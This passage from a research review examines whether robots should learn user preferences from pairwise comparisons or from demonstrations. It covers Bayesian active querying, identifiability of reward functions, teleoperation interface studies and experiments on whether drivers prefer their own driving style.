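The queries also have to link the trajectories together. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical result that, for a fixed set of items, the scores are identifiable up to an added constant only if the comparisons form a strongly connected network. In such a network, a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. If a user compares reaching motions only with each other and pouring motions only with each other, the robot cannot learn whether she prefers her favourite reach to her worst pour.

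Comparisons also don't reveal the scale of the reward, since the answers depend only on the product of β and the reward difference. Bıyık and colleagues therefore limit the length of w to 1. The missing scale matters little when one robot serves one user, because the best trajectory is the same at any scale, but it matters more when a robot has to weigh one person's wishes against another's. In Xing's data, the steepness of people's choices, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a sixfold difference on a task with correct answers. A robot that assumes one β for everyone would therefore misread many people's choices.

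If β also varies from one pair to the next, the robot can even get the order wrong. Xing gives an example with three options, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. In one version, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. Yet the standard model, fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, gives B a score of about 1.1, A about 1.0 and C 0. B scores highest because it beats C much more often than A does. With robots, this could happen if C had an obvious jerk that B lacked, while A's advantage was a clearance that viewers found hard to see, because the model treats a hard-to-see difference as a small one.

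Xing looked for signs of the problem in 15,001 votes between pairs of language models on the public site Chatbot Arena. Giving each model a single score could not fully explain the votes, but the misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison before any correction for noise. The misfit could also have come from pooling votes from people who asked different questions and wanted different things. Ratings would not necessarily do better, because a viewer who overlooks a motion's clearance will not give the motion credit for it in a score either.

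A few absolute judgements can supply some of the information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each item as having an average quality and its own spread of opinion. Comparisons alone cannot identify both, but they can if people also say whether each item passes two fixed thresholds. Suppose "acceptable" means a quality above 4 and "good" means above 7. If a motion passes the first threshold 84% of the time and the second 16% of the time, the thresholds lie one standard deviation below and above its average, so its average is 5.5 and its spread is 1.5. This works only if the thresholds stay fixed, so drift becomes a problem again if a user's idea of "acceptable" changes with her mood.

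### How a robot learns from one answer and chooses the next question

Because each comparison carries so little, researchers take care over which ones they ask. In the method that Bıyık and colleagues use, the robot keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and updates these probabilities after each answer by Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ (probability of this answer if w is true) × (old belief in w)

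In the earlier example of the arm, the pad and the box, trajectory A stops 5 cm from the pad and stays 25 cm from the box on average, while B lands on the pad but stays only 5 cm from the box. The robot in this example considers only three sets of weights, gives each the same probability, and assumes that β is 1. The user then chooses A over B.

| What the user may want | Points per cm from the pad | Points per cm from the box | Chance that she picks A | Belief after she picks A |
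|---|---|---|---|---|
| A balance | −0.2 | 0.1 | 73% | 36% |
| Mostly accuracy | −0.2 | 0.02 | 35% | 17% |
| Mostly clearance | −0.05 | 0.15 | 94% | 46% |

The robot calculates the last column by multiplying each chance by one third and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. One answer has roughly halved the robot's belief that she mostly wants accuracy, but the robot has not ruled that out, because she might have answered by mistake.

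For the next query, the robot looks for the pair of trajectories whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. The measure is mutual information:

information = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer, given w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the user's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her weights, which comes only from noise in her answers. A good question has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the user can give easily.

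| Next query | Expected information |
|---|---|
| A and B again | 0.17 bits |
| B and C, which stays as close to the box as B but stops 10 cm from the pad | 0.07 bits |
| B and D, which stays 25 cm from the box but stops 15 cm from the pad | 0.42 bits |
| Two identical motions | 0 bits |

The robot should ask about B and D. It expects her to choose D 53% of the time, so it is almost completely unsure of the answer. But her choice is fairly predictable under each set of weights. She chooses D 27% of the time if she wants a balance, 7% if she mostly wants accuracy and 90% if she mostly wants clearance. If the two motions were identical, the robot would be just as unsure of her answer but would learn nothing from it.

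A real robot has a continuous range of possible weights and trajectories, so Bıyık and colleagues approximate its belief about the weights with a sample and search for the best pair of trajectories by numerical optimisation. Finding the best series of queries is computationally intractable, so the robot chooses only the best next one. Even this takes time, and participants in the study by Palan and colleagues complained about the wait. Bıyık and colleagues therefore choose queries in batches. The robot cannot use answers within a batch to choose the other queries in it, so it selects queries that are both informative and different from each other, since they might otherwise be nearly identical.

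Active querying makes each answer more informative, but it can't help the user see differences she would otherwise miss. The robot chooses its questions using a model of the errors in her answers. If it wrongly assumes that she notices clearance, it will keep asking questions that it predicts are easy but that she finds hard to judge on screen. Xing makes the general point that choosing queries can't make up for a lack of attention when the choice doesn't affect attention.

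### Demonstrations as choices from a larger menu

It is possible to treat demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose that almost anything a person does to guide a robot is a choice from some set of options, and that people choose better options more often. In a comparison, the set contains the two trajectories on the screen. In a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have produced. The probability that she demonstrates ξ_D is then

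P(ξ_D) = exp(βR(ξ_D)) / Σ exp(βR(ξ))

where the sum runs over all feasible trajectories. With only two trajectories in the sum, this becomes the noisily rational model for comparisons.

Under the formula, a robot can learn a lot from a demonstration because choosing one trajectory over a thousand others rules out many more reward functions than choosing it over one other. Even a clumsy demonstration may be as informative as several comparisons. If a robot can distinguish 1,024 trajectories, and a demonstration shows only that the user's favourite is among a particular 100 of them, the robot gains 3.4 bits, more than it could get from three flawless comparisons. Some methods therefore start with a demonstration and then refine the result with comparisons.

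Jeon and colleagues also point out the risk that the robot will wrongly guess which options the user had. The user sees both options in a comparison, but nobody lists the options in a demonstration. Suppose the user wants a balance of accuracy and clearance and demonstrates trajectory A, which stops 5 cm short of the pad. The robot assumes she could also have produced F, which keeps the same clearance and lands exactly on the pad. F is better than A under all three sets of weights, but only slightly better if she mostly wants clearance. If the robot considers only A and F, its belief that she mostly wants clearance rises from 33% to 45%. In fact, she stopped short because her joystick could not produce F.

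So in this framework, the claim that people cannot steer robots with many joints means that the robot has included trajectories in the set that the user could not reach. One remedy is to ask for comparisons. Another is to give the robot a better model of the controls, so that it leaves F out and the 5 cm miss no longer counts as evidence about what she wants.

Ratings fit the framework less neatly. Jeon and colleagues interpret a simple reward or punishment as a comparison between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. A thumbs-up then means the motion was at least as good as expected. This matches the psychologists' suspicion that people score things relative to something else, but a robot can rarely determine what a user expected.

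### What demonstrations leave open

Demonstrations also leave part of the reward undetermined, even when the demonstrator follows the model exactly and gives unlimited demonstrations. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that expert behaviour identifies a reward function only up to a potential, a quantity that depends on the state alone. Suppose the arm earns 3 points whenever it moves over the table and loses 3 whenever it leaves. If every attempt starts and ends away from the table, these points always cancel and never change which motion is best, so a demonstrator would behave the same way with or without them.

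This ambiguity is mostly harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes a more troublesome one involving chance outcomes. Suppose a robot with a slippery gripper drops one cup in ten. One user loses 10 points when a cup falls. Another doesn't mind breakages but dislikes the robot lifting cups at all, and loses 1 point every time it tries. Both users lose an average of 1 point per attempt, so they would give identical demonstrations. If the robot had a better gripper, the first user would be happy for it to lift cups, but the second would still object. A comparison could easily tell the two users apart, because only the first would strongly prefer a video in which the cup doesn't fall to one in which it does.

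Comparisons can therefore reveal things that demonstrations cannot, for reasons unrelated to the person's skill at demonstrating. When the queries are narrow, demonstrations can also reveal things that comparisons miss. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot crosses a room with a rug. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal provides no information about how much the person values reaching it, while a demonstration that ends at the goal does.

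Whether these statistical differences matter depends on what the robot will do with the reward function. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) start from the set of all reward functions that fit the feedback. Each demonstration or comparison shrinks this set. Most existing methods then pick one member arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli suggest instead choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across the remaining reward functions.

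Suppose the robot knows that a user loses 0.2 points per centimetre from the pad, and has inferred from her answers that she gains between 0.05 and 0.2 points per centimetre from the box. It has to choose between A and a more cautious trajectory E, which stops 15 cm from the pad and stays 40 cm from the box. A is 1 point worse for her than E if each centimetre from the box is worth 0.2 points, while E is 1.25 points worse than A if it is worth 0.05. A is the robust choice because its worst-case loss is smaller. A method that picked 0.15, which fits her answers equally well, would choose E. The robot can stop asking questions once the worst-case loss is tolerable, so if a loss of 1 point is acceptable, it can stop now.

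### Whether bias is a reason to prefer comparisons

Advocates of comparisons argue that people's biases spoil their demonstrations. But a robot needs a model of the person to interpret comparisons as well as demonstrations, and the model can be wrong in both cases.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) states the problem in its most general form. A person's behaviour depends on both what she wants and how she pursues it, but an observer sees only the behaviour. The same actions fit a sensible person who wants one thing and a perverse person who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the true one. The observer therefore has to assume something about how people act.

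The same argument applies to comparisons. If we reverse the sign of every reward and of β, the noisily rational model predicts the same answers. We treat a choice of A as evidence that A is better because we assume that β is positive. That assumption is hard to doubt when someone chooses between two short videos. The best argument for comparisons is that interpreting a choice between two visible options takes less theory than interpreting a choice from thousands of imagined ones.

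A model of a person is always slightly wrong, so it matters how much small errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed tiny biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the reward. They also identified conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Under those conditions, a better model of the user's biases helps the robot infer the reward, and the robot can still learn from demonstrations with an imperfect model.

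In *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various systematic biases and had a robot infer their rewards from their behaviour. The robot sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether when it mistook the biases for random noise, but if it modelled them correctly, it could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

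A biased user's choices can reveal more about her preferences than a rational user's. Suppose a direct path has a 1% chance of bumping the box, and a detour loses half a point. A rational user takes the detour only if the penalty for a bump is more than 50 points. A user who exaggerates the risk tenfold takes it if the penalty is more than 5. Now suppose the true penalty is either 3 or 20. The rational user takes the direct path in both cases, so her choice reveals nothing, but the biased user takes the detour only if the penalty is 20. A robot that knows she exaggerates the risk can therefore tell the two cases apart, though one that doesn't will see the detour and conclude that the penalty is over 50. If the true penalty were either 20 or 80, the rational user's choice would be more informative, because the biased user would take the detour in both cases.

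Ordinary noise in people's choices can help in the same way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares three models of a demonstrator. If she is perfectly optimal, her demonstrations can't rule out any change to the reward function that preserves the best behaviour. If she is noisily rational, the only changes they can't rule out are adding potentials and redistributing rewards among chance outcomes, because her mistakes show which errors she considers serious. Similarly, when a user compares two motions and always picks the better one, the robot can infer only their order. If she picks it 73% of the time and the robot knows that her β is 1, it can also infer that the gap in reward is about 1.

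Bias is therefore a reason to prefer comparisons to demonstrations only when robots model it worse in demonstrations. That may often be true, since a demonstration depends not only on what the user wants but also on her skill, the controls she uses and her beliefs about what the robot can do.

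## Experiments on how well people can steer robots with many joints

Bıyık lists difficult teleoperation and a robot's many degrees of freedom as separate reasons why demonstrations fall short. In practice the two are closely linked, because extra joints cause the most trouble when the user's device can't move them together.

### Why an arm is hard to steer with a joystick

A robot's gripper can slide forwards, sideways and upwards, and turn about each of those directions, which makes six independent movements. An arm with seven joints has one more than it needs for these movements, so it can swing its elbow while holding the gripper still, as a person can with a hand flat on a table. Opening and closing the gripper needs another control.

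A joystick with two axes can't control all of the robot's movements at once, so it usually has several modes. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021) describes a joystick that moves the robot horizontally in one mode and controls its height and yaw (turning left or right) in another. A computer converts these commands into joint movements, so the user doesn't have to work out which joints to turn. Suppose a third mode tilts the gripper and a fourth opens and closes it. To pour a cup of water into a bowl, the user might go through these steps.

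| Step | Mode | Switches so far |
|---|---|---|
| Line the gripper up with the cup | Horizontal | 0 |
| Lower it and turn it to face the cup | Height and yaw | 1 |
| Move it forward until the cup is between its fingers | Horizontal | 2 |
| Close it | Gripper | 3 |
| Lift the cup | Height and yaw | 4 |
| Carry the cup to the bowl | Horizontal | 5 |
| Start to tilt the cup | Tilt | 6 |
| Move the lip of the cup back over the bowl | Horizontal | 7 |
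| Finish pouring | Tilt | 8 |

She switches modes eight times. If a single button cycles through the modes in the order horizontal, height and yaw, tilt, gripper, she has to press it 18 times. The joystick user has to alternate between tilting the cup and shifting it, which someone pouring by hand does at the same time.

For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016) interviewed daily users of the JACO assistive arm and found that mode switching was a key problem because it takes time and mental effort. Even able-bodied users spent about 17.4% of their time switching modes. Users were more satisfied when the robot switched automatically. *Incrementally Learned Shared Autonomy and Intelligent Mode Switching for Assistive Teleoperation* describes a newer version of automatic switching, in which a large language model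 chooses the mode and learns from the user's corrections.

Some devices have enough axes that the user doesn't have to switch modes. A 3D mouse, or SpaceMouse, is a small desktop device that lets the user command all six movements of the gripper with one hand. With a virtual-reality (VR) controller, the gripper copies the movements of the user's hand. But a human wrist can't turn as far as a robot's, so the user has to pause the robot, turn her wrist back and start again. The computer also usually controls the robot's elbow, and may swing it closer to an obstacle than the user would like.

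Controlling a robot from a distance causes other problems. A user who picks up a paper cup remotely may not feel it start to buckle, and may struggle to tell on a flat screen whether the gripper is in front of the cup or behind it. Video delay also makes her overshoot. If the picture reaches her half a second late and the gripper is moving at 10 cm per second, the gripper is already 5 cm past the pad when she sees it arrive. She then steers back and may overshoot the other way.

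### Guiding the arm by hand

In kinesthetic teaching, the user guides the robot's arm by hand while its motors support its weight. She can feel contact and the limits of the joints, and she can't demonstrate a motion that the joints don't allow. But she has to control the whole arm, including the elbow. Users often move the joints one at a time, so the motion is less coordinated than a natural reach.

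Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012), in *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, asked 34 students with no experience of robotics or machine learning to teach Simon, a humanoid robot with seven joints in each arm. They taught it tasks with a clear goal, such as stacking a block or closing the lid of a box, and gestures, such as a salute. In continuous demonstrations, the robot recorded the arm's whole movement. In keyframe demonstrations, the student moved the arm to each position and said "Record frame", and the robot worked out the path between the recorded positions.

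After trying both methods, 22 of the students edited keyframes, first in their own demonstration and then in a ready-made motion that narrowly failed at the task. Two of the researchers scored how well the robot performed the goal tasks it had learned.

| Teaching method | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous demonstration | 16 of 34 | 9 of 34 | 9 of 34 |
| Keyframes | 9 of 34 | 14 of 34 | 11 of 34 |
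| Keyframes, with editing | 10 of 22 | 4 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| Editing a ready-made motion that just failed | 14 of 22 | 6 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Akgun and colleagues chose fairly easy tasks and let the students practise, but fewer than half of the students succeeded fully with a continuous demonstration. The students did best when they corrected a motion that was already nearly right. Since they always did this last, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

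Continuous demonstrations took 19 seconds on average and keyframe demonstrations took 34, partly because students could stop and think between keyframes. Students prepared more for continuous demonstrations, where they could not pause. They hardly moved the arm in 17 of the keyframe practice sessions, compared with 4 of the continuous ones. They rated the two methods similarly for ease and enjoyment.

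Keyframes leave out some of what a user wants. Students often forgot to record the positions needed to move the arm around an obstacle, and added them only after watching the robot hit it. Suppose a user teaches the robot to reach the pad behind the box and records only the start and the end. The robot's path between them may go through the box. If the robot treats the whole path as her choice, it will conclude that she doesn't mind hitting the box, even though she chose only the endpoints.

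### Letting the robot help with the steering

Another remedy is to keep the joystick but change what it does. Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, trained a neural network on demonstrations of related tasks. One half of the network compresses each movement of the joints into one or two numbers. The other half rebuilds the movement from those numbers:

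â = φ(z, s)

Here z is the pair of numbers, s is the arm's current state and â is the rebuilt movement. Training reduces the squared difference between â and the movement in the demonstration. When the user takes over, her joystick supplies z. For pouring, one joystick axis might move the cup parallel to the table while the other tilts it, so she could do both at once without switching modes.

The arm's state matters because the same push on the joystick should do different things at different points in a task. Losey and colleagues tested this with a simulated five-joint arm that had to move its hand along a wave. A network that wasn't given the arm's state made errors about as large as those of a standard linear method. Including the state reduced the errors to between 1% and 4% of that level.

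Losey and colleagues then had 11 people use a real seven-joint arm to make a simplified apple pie by fetching, pouring and stirring ingredients. The ordinary controls used two joysticks and a button that switched between moving the gripper and turning it, while the learned controls used one joystick. The network had trained on less than seven minutes of demonstrations in which someone guided the arm by hand. Participants finished faster with the learned controls and found the task easier, but they showed no clear preference for them. Some said they enjoyed the greater freedom of the ordinary controls. One participant using the learned controls accidentally turned the arm upside down while pouring flour and could not recover, because the training demonstrations had not covered that position.

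Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, study robots that help the user while she steers. In one common form of help, the robot guesses her goal and blends its own suggestion with her command:

motion = α × (robot's suggestion) + (1 − α) × (user's command)

The robot may raise α, the weight given to its own suggestion, as it becomes more confident of the user's goal. The HARMONIC dataset, which Losey and colleagues used, records 24 people guiding a fork to one of three morsels of food with different levels of help. The best results came when α was two-thirds, so that the robot's suggestion counted twice as much as the user's command, and full assistance did worse.

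Losey and colleagues gave ten other people the same eating task with the learned controls and no further help. They reached the right morsel in 44 of 50 trials, a higher rate than at any level of assistance in HARMONIC. They also took less time and moved the fork a shorter distance than people had with the best level of assistance. But the two groups took part in separate experiments, so differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

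Both kinds of help make it easier to finish a task, but they can make the motion worse evidence of what the user wants. Suppose she steers 3 cm to the left to keep clear of the box, while the robot predicts that she will go straight for the pad and suggests 3 cm to the right. With α at two-thirds, the gripper moves 1 cm to the right. If the robot learned from this motion, it would partly be learning from its own prediction. It could avoid this by learning from her joystick commands instead. With the learned controls, she may be unable to show a wide detour if nobody demonstrated one during training.

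### The same people with different controls

More recent studies have compared devices directly. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot arm three tasks by guiding it by hand, steering it with a gamepad's joysticks, and moving a hand in front of a sensor. Five had never guided a robot by hand, and seven had never steered one with gestures. The robot then replayed each demonstration, usually at least three times. The table gives the share of successful replays and the average length of a demonstration.

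| Task | By hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a peg and drop it in a bowl | 88%, 17 s | 99%, 26 s | 93%, 38 s |
| Touch a point with a probe | 83%, 20 s | 80%, 39 s | 72%, 42 s |
| Wrap a cable round a fixture | 58%, 24 s | 53%, 65 s | 49%, 75 s |

The joystick did best on the peg, which users could pick up from above without turning the wrist much. Guiding by hand did best on the two harder tasks, but it beat the joystick by only three and five percentage points. With eight people, those gaps could be chance. The differences in time are clearer. Wrapping the cable took nearly three times as long with a joystick as by hand.

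Participants rated the mental demand of guiding by hand at 1.7 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for the joystick and 3.7 for gestures. The joystick was the least physically demanding. All eight participants found guiding by hand the easiest, but two said they would prefer gestures in future. Vanc and colleagues note an earlier comparison in which a gamepad improved some measures of demonstration quality, although programming took longer.

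Robots can learn from demonstrations instead of simply replaying them. *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compared three ways of demonstrating tasks on a seven-joint arm: guiding it by hand, using a VR controller and using a SpaceMouse. One person, equally practised with all three, gave 100 demonstrations with each method for each of three tasks. The researchers trained a separate neural network on each set of 100 and tested it 20 times. Guiding the arm by hand produced the most successful robots for opening a drawer, by a large margin, and for turning a glass upside down.

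Demonstrations by hand did worst for pressing down the pump on a bottle of sanitiser. When a person pushes the arm down, she supplies the force, but the robot recorded only where its gripper went. When it returned to the same positions, it did not press hard enough. Li and colleagues corrected the recordings by having the robot aim further. It then succeeded on the second attempt, but its motion became jerky, and the network learned from that jerky motion. A force sensor might have solved this, but they did not have one.

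Li and colleagues also gave the devices to 12 students, half of whom considered themselves experts at training robots. The students needed less practice to feel confident guiding the arm by hand than using the other devices. They also found guiding it by hand less frustrating and less mentally demanding, but more tiring. Most preferred this method for controlling the arm in a single task. For collecting a large dataset, most chose one of the other devices, which are also used to collect most existing large datasets.

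A demonstrator may not need to guide the robot by hand every time. For the glass, the robot succeeded in 75% of trials with 100 demonstrations, some given by hand and some with the VR controller. It succeeded in 70% when all 100 were given by hand, a difference of one trial in 20.

The best device can depend on the movement. In *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (Aoki and Itadera, 2026), 23 people used a six-joint arm to push buttons and turn knobs as many times as they could in three minutes. After a practice session, they pushed more buttons with a VR controller than with a 3D mouse, by about one standard deviation. The 20 people in the knob analysis did better with the 3D mouse, by 0.7 standard deviations. To turn a knob halfway round with the VR controller, users had to make a large wrist movement or several smaller ones, but with the 3D mouse they could hold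 a small twist.

The number of joints cannot explain this reversal, because the arm was the same throughout. A general lack of skill cannot explain it either, because the same people did better with each device on one of the tasks. *Static Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that most earlier evaluations of such devices used static tasks, so they give less guidance about dynamic ones.

People can also demonstrate a task without moving a robot. *Characterizing Input Methods* (2019) introduced tongs with built-in sensors and compared them with using a bare hand, guiding a robot by hand, and teleoperating it. The tongs produced high-quality demonstrations and corresponded well to the robot that would use those demonstrations. Users reach with their own arms, so they don't have to coordinate the robot's joints, but the robot still has to find joint movements that put its gripper in the same places.

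### When the task succeeds but the motion is clumsy

Most failures Vanc and colleagues saw came from mistakes in handling objects, such as a slipping grasp or a badly aligned probe, rather than from misunderstanding the goal. The robot can detect these failures if it can check whether the peg landed in the bowl. A clumsy success is harder to interpret, because the robot may treat the clumsy movements as ones the person prefers.

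In the study by Akgun and colleagues, some students struggled to move the arm, especially at the start of a motion. This usually didn't affect tasks such as touching a point, but it did affect gestures, where the whole motion matters. Two animation experts rated the gestures as closer to perfection when students had taught them with keyframes, which leave out the wobbles between positions. Their ratings for emphasis and conveying intent also favoured keyframes, but not significantly.

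The same eight people took 24 seconds to wrap a cable by hand and 65 seconds with a joystick, though their preferred speed presumably hadn't changed. A robot that copied the slow joystick motion could still wrap the cable, but a robot that inferred their preferred speed from how fast they worked would get a very different answer depending on the device.

A robot can become very confident in such a mistake. Suppose a user's hand-tracking device adds four wobbles to an otherwise good motion. The robot initially considers it equally likely that she loses 1 point for each wobble or that she doesn't mind them. It also assumes that she could have produced the same motion without wobbles, and that her rationality coefficient is 1. Under these assumptions, the chance that she would choose the wobbly motion is 1.8% if she minds wobbles and 50% if she doesn't. After one demonstration, the robot's belief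 that she minds them falls from 50% to 3%.

Li and colleagues describe this problem with a formula in which a "modifier" that depends on the device changes the person's intended action. A joystick, for instance, makes it easy to move in straight lines. The robot observes only the modified action. One way to estimate the modifier would be to have the same person demonstrate the same task with two devices. If her path is straight with a joystick and curved when she guides the arm by hand, the straightness probably came from the joystick.

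Clumsy control may also make even successful demonstrations worse for a robot to learn from. For the drawer and the glass, the demonstrator's actions in similar positions varied more with the VR controller and SpaceMouse than by hand, and the robots that learned from them succeeded less often. The study doesn't prove that the variation caused the lower success, since the devices differed in other ways too.

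### How much of the difficulty comes from the interface

The comparisons support much of the usual reply to this premise, that people need better controls. Changing the device cut the time to wrap a cable by almost two-thirds, and which of two devices was better depended on the task. In the study by Li and colleagues, the demonstrator had practised equally with all three devices, but the quality of the resulting robots still depended on which one that person used.

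People have some difficulty with every device. Barely half of the replayed cable wraps succeeded, even though people had guided the arm by hand, and many of the students who taught Simon failed at simple tasks. Li and colleagues left their six novices out of the analysis of data quality because the novices' demonstrations were so noisy and varied. Practice probably helps, since Vanc and colleagues found that people who repeated a demonstration were typically more direct and reliable the second time. Their participants usually recorded only one demonstration for each version of a task, so the study provides little evidence of how good they could become.

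The two main comparisons, by Vanc and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, did not test leader-follower systems, the interface best suited to an arm with many joints. In these systems, the user moves one arm and the robot copies it. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) explains that when the two arms have matching joints, each joint can follow its counterpart, which makes control precise and intuitive. The method also keeps two-armed movements synchronized. *U-ARM* (2025) adds that the leader arm physically prevents the user from demonstrating motions that the robot can't perform. It lists a price of $24,000 for ALOHA, a well-known leader-follower system, and $500 for a VR headset, and it presents a design for a much cheaper leader arm than ALOHA's.

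Other new devices try to restore the user's sense of touch. *DEX-Mouse* (2026) presents an interface with force feedback for controlling robotic hands. Its user study compares three interfaces in two setups, one with the robotic hand attached to the user's own arm and one with the hand on a separate seven-joint robot. This design can help separate the difficulty of controlling the fingers from that of controlling a distant arm.

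None of the device comparisons varied the number of joints, so they do not directly test whether people give worse demonstrations on robots with more joints. An experimenter could test this by having the same people perform the same task on a four-joint and a seven-joint arm with the same type of control. The result would probably depend on the type of control, because a joystick that moves each joint separately needs another mode for every two extra joints, while a matching leader arm lets the user move all the joints at once.

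For now, the premise applies most strongly to people who cannot use the better interfaces. Guiding a robot arm by hand requires strength and access to the robot, and using a leader arm or VR controller requires being able to move one's own arm freely. Many people who rely on assistive robots can't do this, and some struggle even to press the button that changes modes. They may still be able to watch two motions and indicate which they prefer.

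## Experiments on whether people demonstrate what they want

Even people who have no trouble with the controls may not demonstrate what they want. The main evidence Bıyık and colleagues cite for this is the 2017 driving study by Basu and colleagues.

### Drivers who rejected their own driving

Basu and colleagues had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile track in a simulator with a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. The drive included tasks such as passing slow cars and turning at traffic lights. The students later returned as passengers and rode through four of these tasks, each in four styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They didn't know that one of the styles was theirs. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator's steering and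 brakes.

After riding through a task in all four styles, the students rated each style on 7-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also gave each style a defensiveness score, based on measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. The styles they preferred were more defensive than their own (p = .0121, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1.2% of the time). Yet most thought they were choosing their own style. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of .86 with that of the style they believed was theirs, but the correlation between the believed style and their actual style was only .40. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% of students failed to identify their own driving, only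 somewhat better than the 75% expected from guessing among four styles.

These results are weaker than they first appear. Nine of the 15 students preferred another style at least once, so the other six apparently put their own style first, or joint first, on all four tasks. The p-value comes from a test that counts each student's choice on each task as a separate observation, giving about 60 in total. One student's choices probably resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger. When Basu and colleagues analysed the tasks one at a time, they found significant effects on only two of the four. On another task, where several students had driven more defensively than the defensive car, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. One student complained about a recording of their own driving: "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably."

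The high correlation between the style students preferred and the style they believed was their own is also hard to interpret, because they rated both in the same interview. Someone who considers herself a good driver may assume that the style she likes best is her own.

The study also measured preferences with ratings, which advocates of comparisons consider unreliable. If ratings are too unreliable to teach a robot, they are also weak evidence that people reject their own demonstrations. But random errors in the ratings can't easily explain why students preferred defensive driving. On the left-turn task, which had one of the two significant effects, the aggressive car had a defensiveness score of −1.82 and the defensive car 0.77. The scores are standardised, so the students' own should average about zero. Students who rated the styles at random would therefore have picked a style more aggressive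 than their own, on average. The students had also ridden in all four styles before rating them, so their ratings were partly comparisons.

### Driving and being driven

Basu and colleagues asked the students to drive as they would on real roads, not to show how a self-driving car should drive. The recordings may therefore show accurately how the students drive, but not how they want to be driven. A person can want the two to differ without contradicting herself. A driver who follows the car ahead closely knows when she is about to brake, but a passenger has to trust that the car will. The researchers cite earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control.

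Suppose a driver leaves a gap of 1.5 seconds to the car ahead but would want a self-driving car to leave 2 seconds. At 100 km/h, these gaps are about 42 and 56 metres, so a car that copied her would follow about 14 metres too closely, even though she had made no mistake. Similarly, a user who guides a robot arm's gripper past her own face knows where it will go next, but she might want much more clearance when the robot moves by itself.

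Basu and colleagues conclude that users may be unable to demonstrate the style they want, but they didn't test this. The researchers made the aggressive and defensive cars by demonstration, so people can evidently demonstrate more than one style. In a direct test, each participant would drive as they would like to be driven, then ride in both recordings.

### Whether extra caution would be enough

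Later studies suggest that many people want a car to drive more cautiously than they do, but they differ in how much more. Adding a fixed amount of caution to what a car learns from demonstrations would therefore probably not suit all of them.

Craig and Nojoumian, in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, report a Florida Atlantic University survey of 352 people. Participants answered questions about their own driving, such as how fast they drove on the highway, and then similar questions about how they expected a self-driving car to behave. Each answer scored 0 if cautious, 0.5 if moderate and 1 if aggressive. People's own driving averaged 0.482 and their expectations of the car averaged 0.381. Each score combined six questions, so the gap is equivalent to choosing an answer one step more cautious for the car on just over one of them.

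The gap was larger for women, whose average fell from 0.470 to 0.336, than for men, whose average fell from 0.497 to 0.439. Among people who said they trusted self-driving cars, the difference was not significant. Craig and Nojoumian conclude that these people want a car that drives as they do, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there is none.

Nobody drove in this survey, so it compares what people expect from a car with how they believe they drive. In the study by Basu and colleagues, the two largely matched. But that study's simulator offered only four driving styles, so students who wanted a car slightly more cautious than they believed they were may have had no closer match. Some survey answers may also reflect what people think a manufacturer would allow. Someone who drives more than 5 mph over the limit may not expect a company to sell a car that does the same.

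Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, tested whether people want a car to drive as they do. Participants rode along rural roads in a motion simulator, in two kinds of weather and four driving styles, one of which imitated their own. They preferred a more passive style, and the researchers could not confirm that people want their own style. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness, which may have removed some of the people who most disliked sharp steering.

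In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) found a wider range of preferences. They trained a neural network on simulated highway driving, then had 24 other people drive and then be driven in versions of their own style. One version copied them, while others were more aggressive or more cautious. More than 25% preferred the cautious version and more than 20% preferred the aggressive one. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive version as more competent and trustworthy than the copy, whereas earlier research had suggested that aggressive drivers want a calmer car. Schrum and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, and with 24 people and many correlations, some of the patterns may be due to chance.

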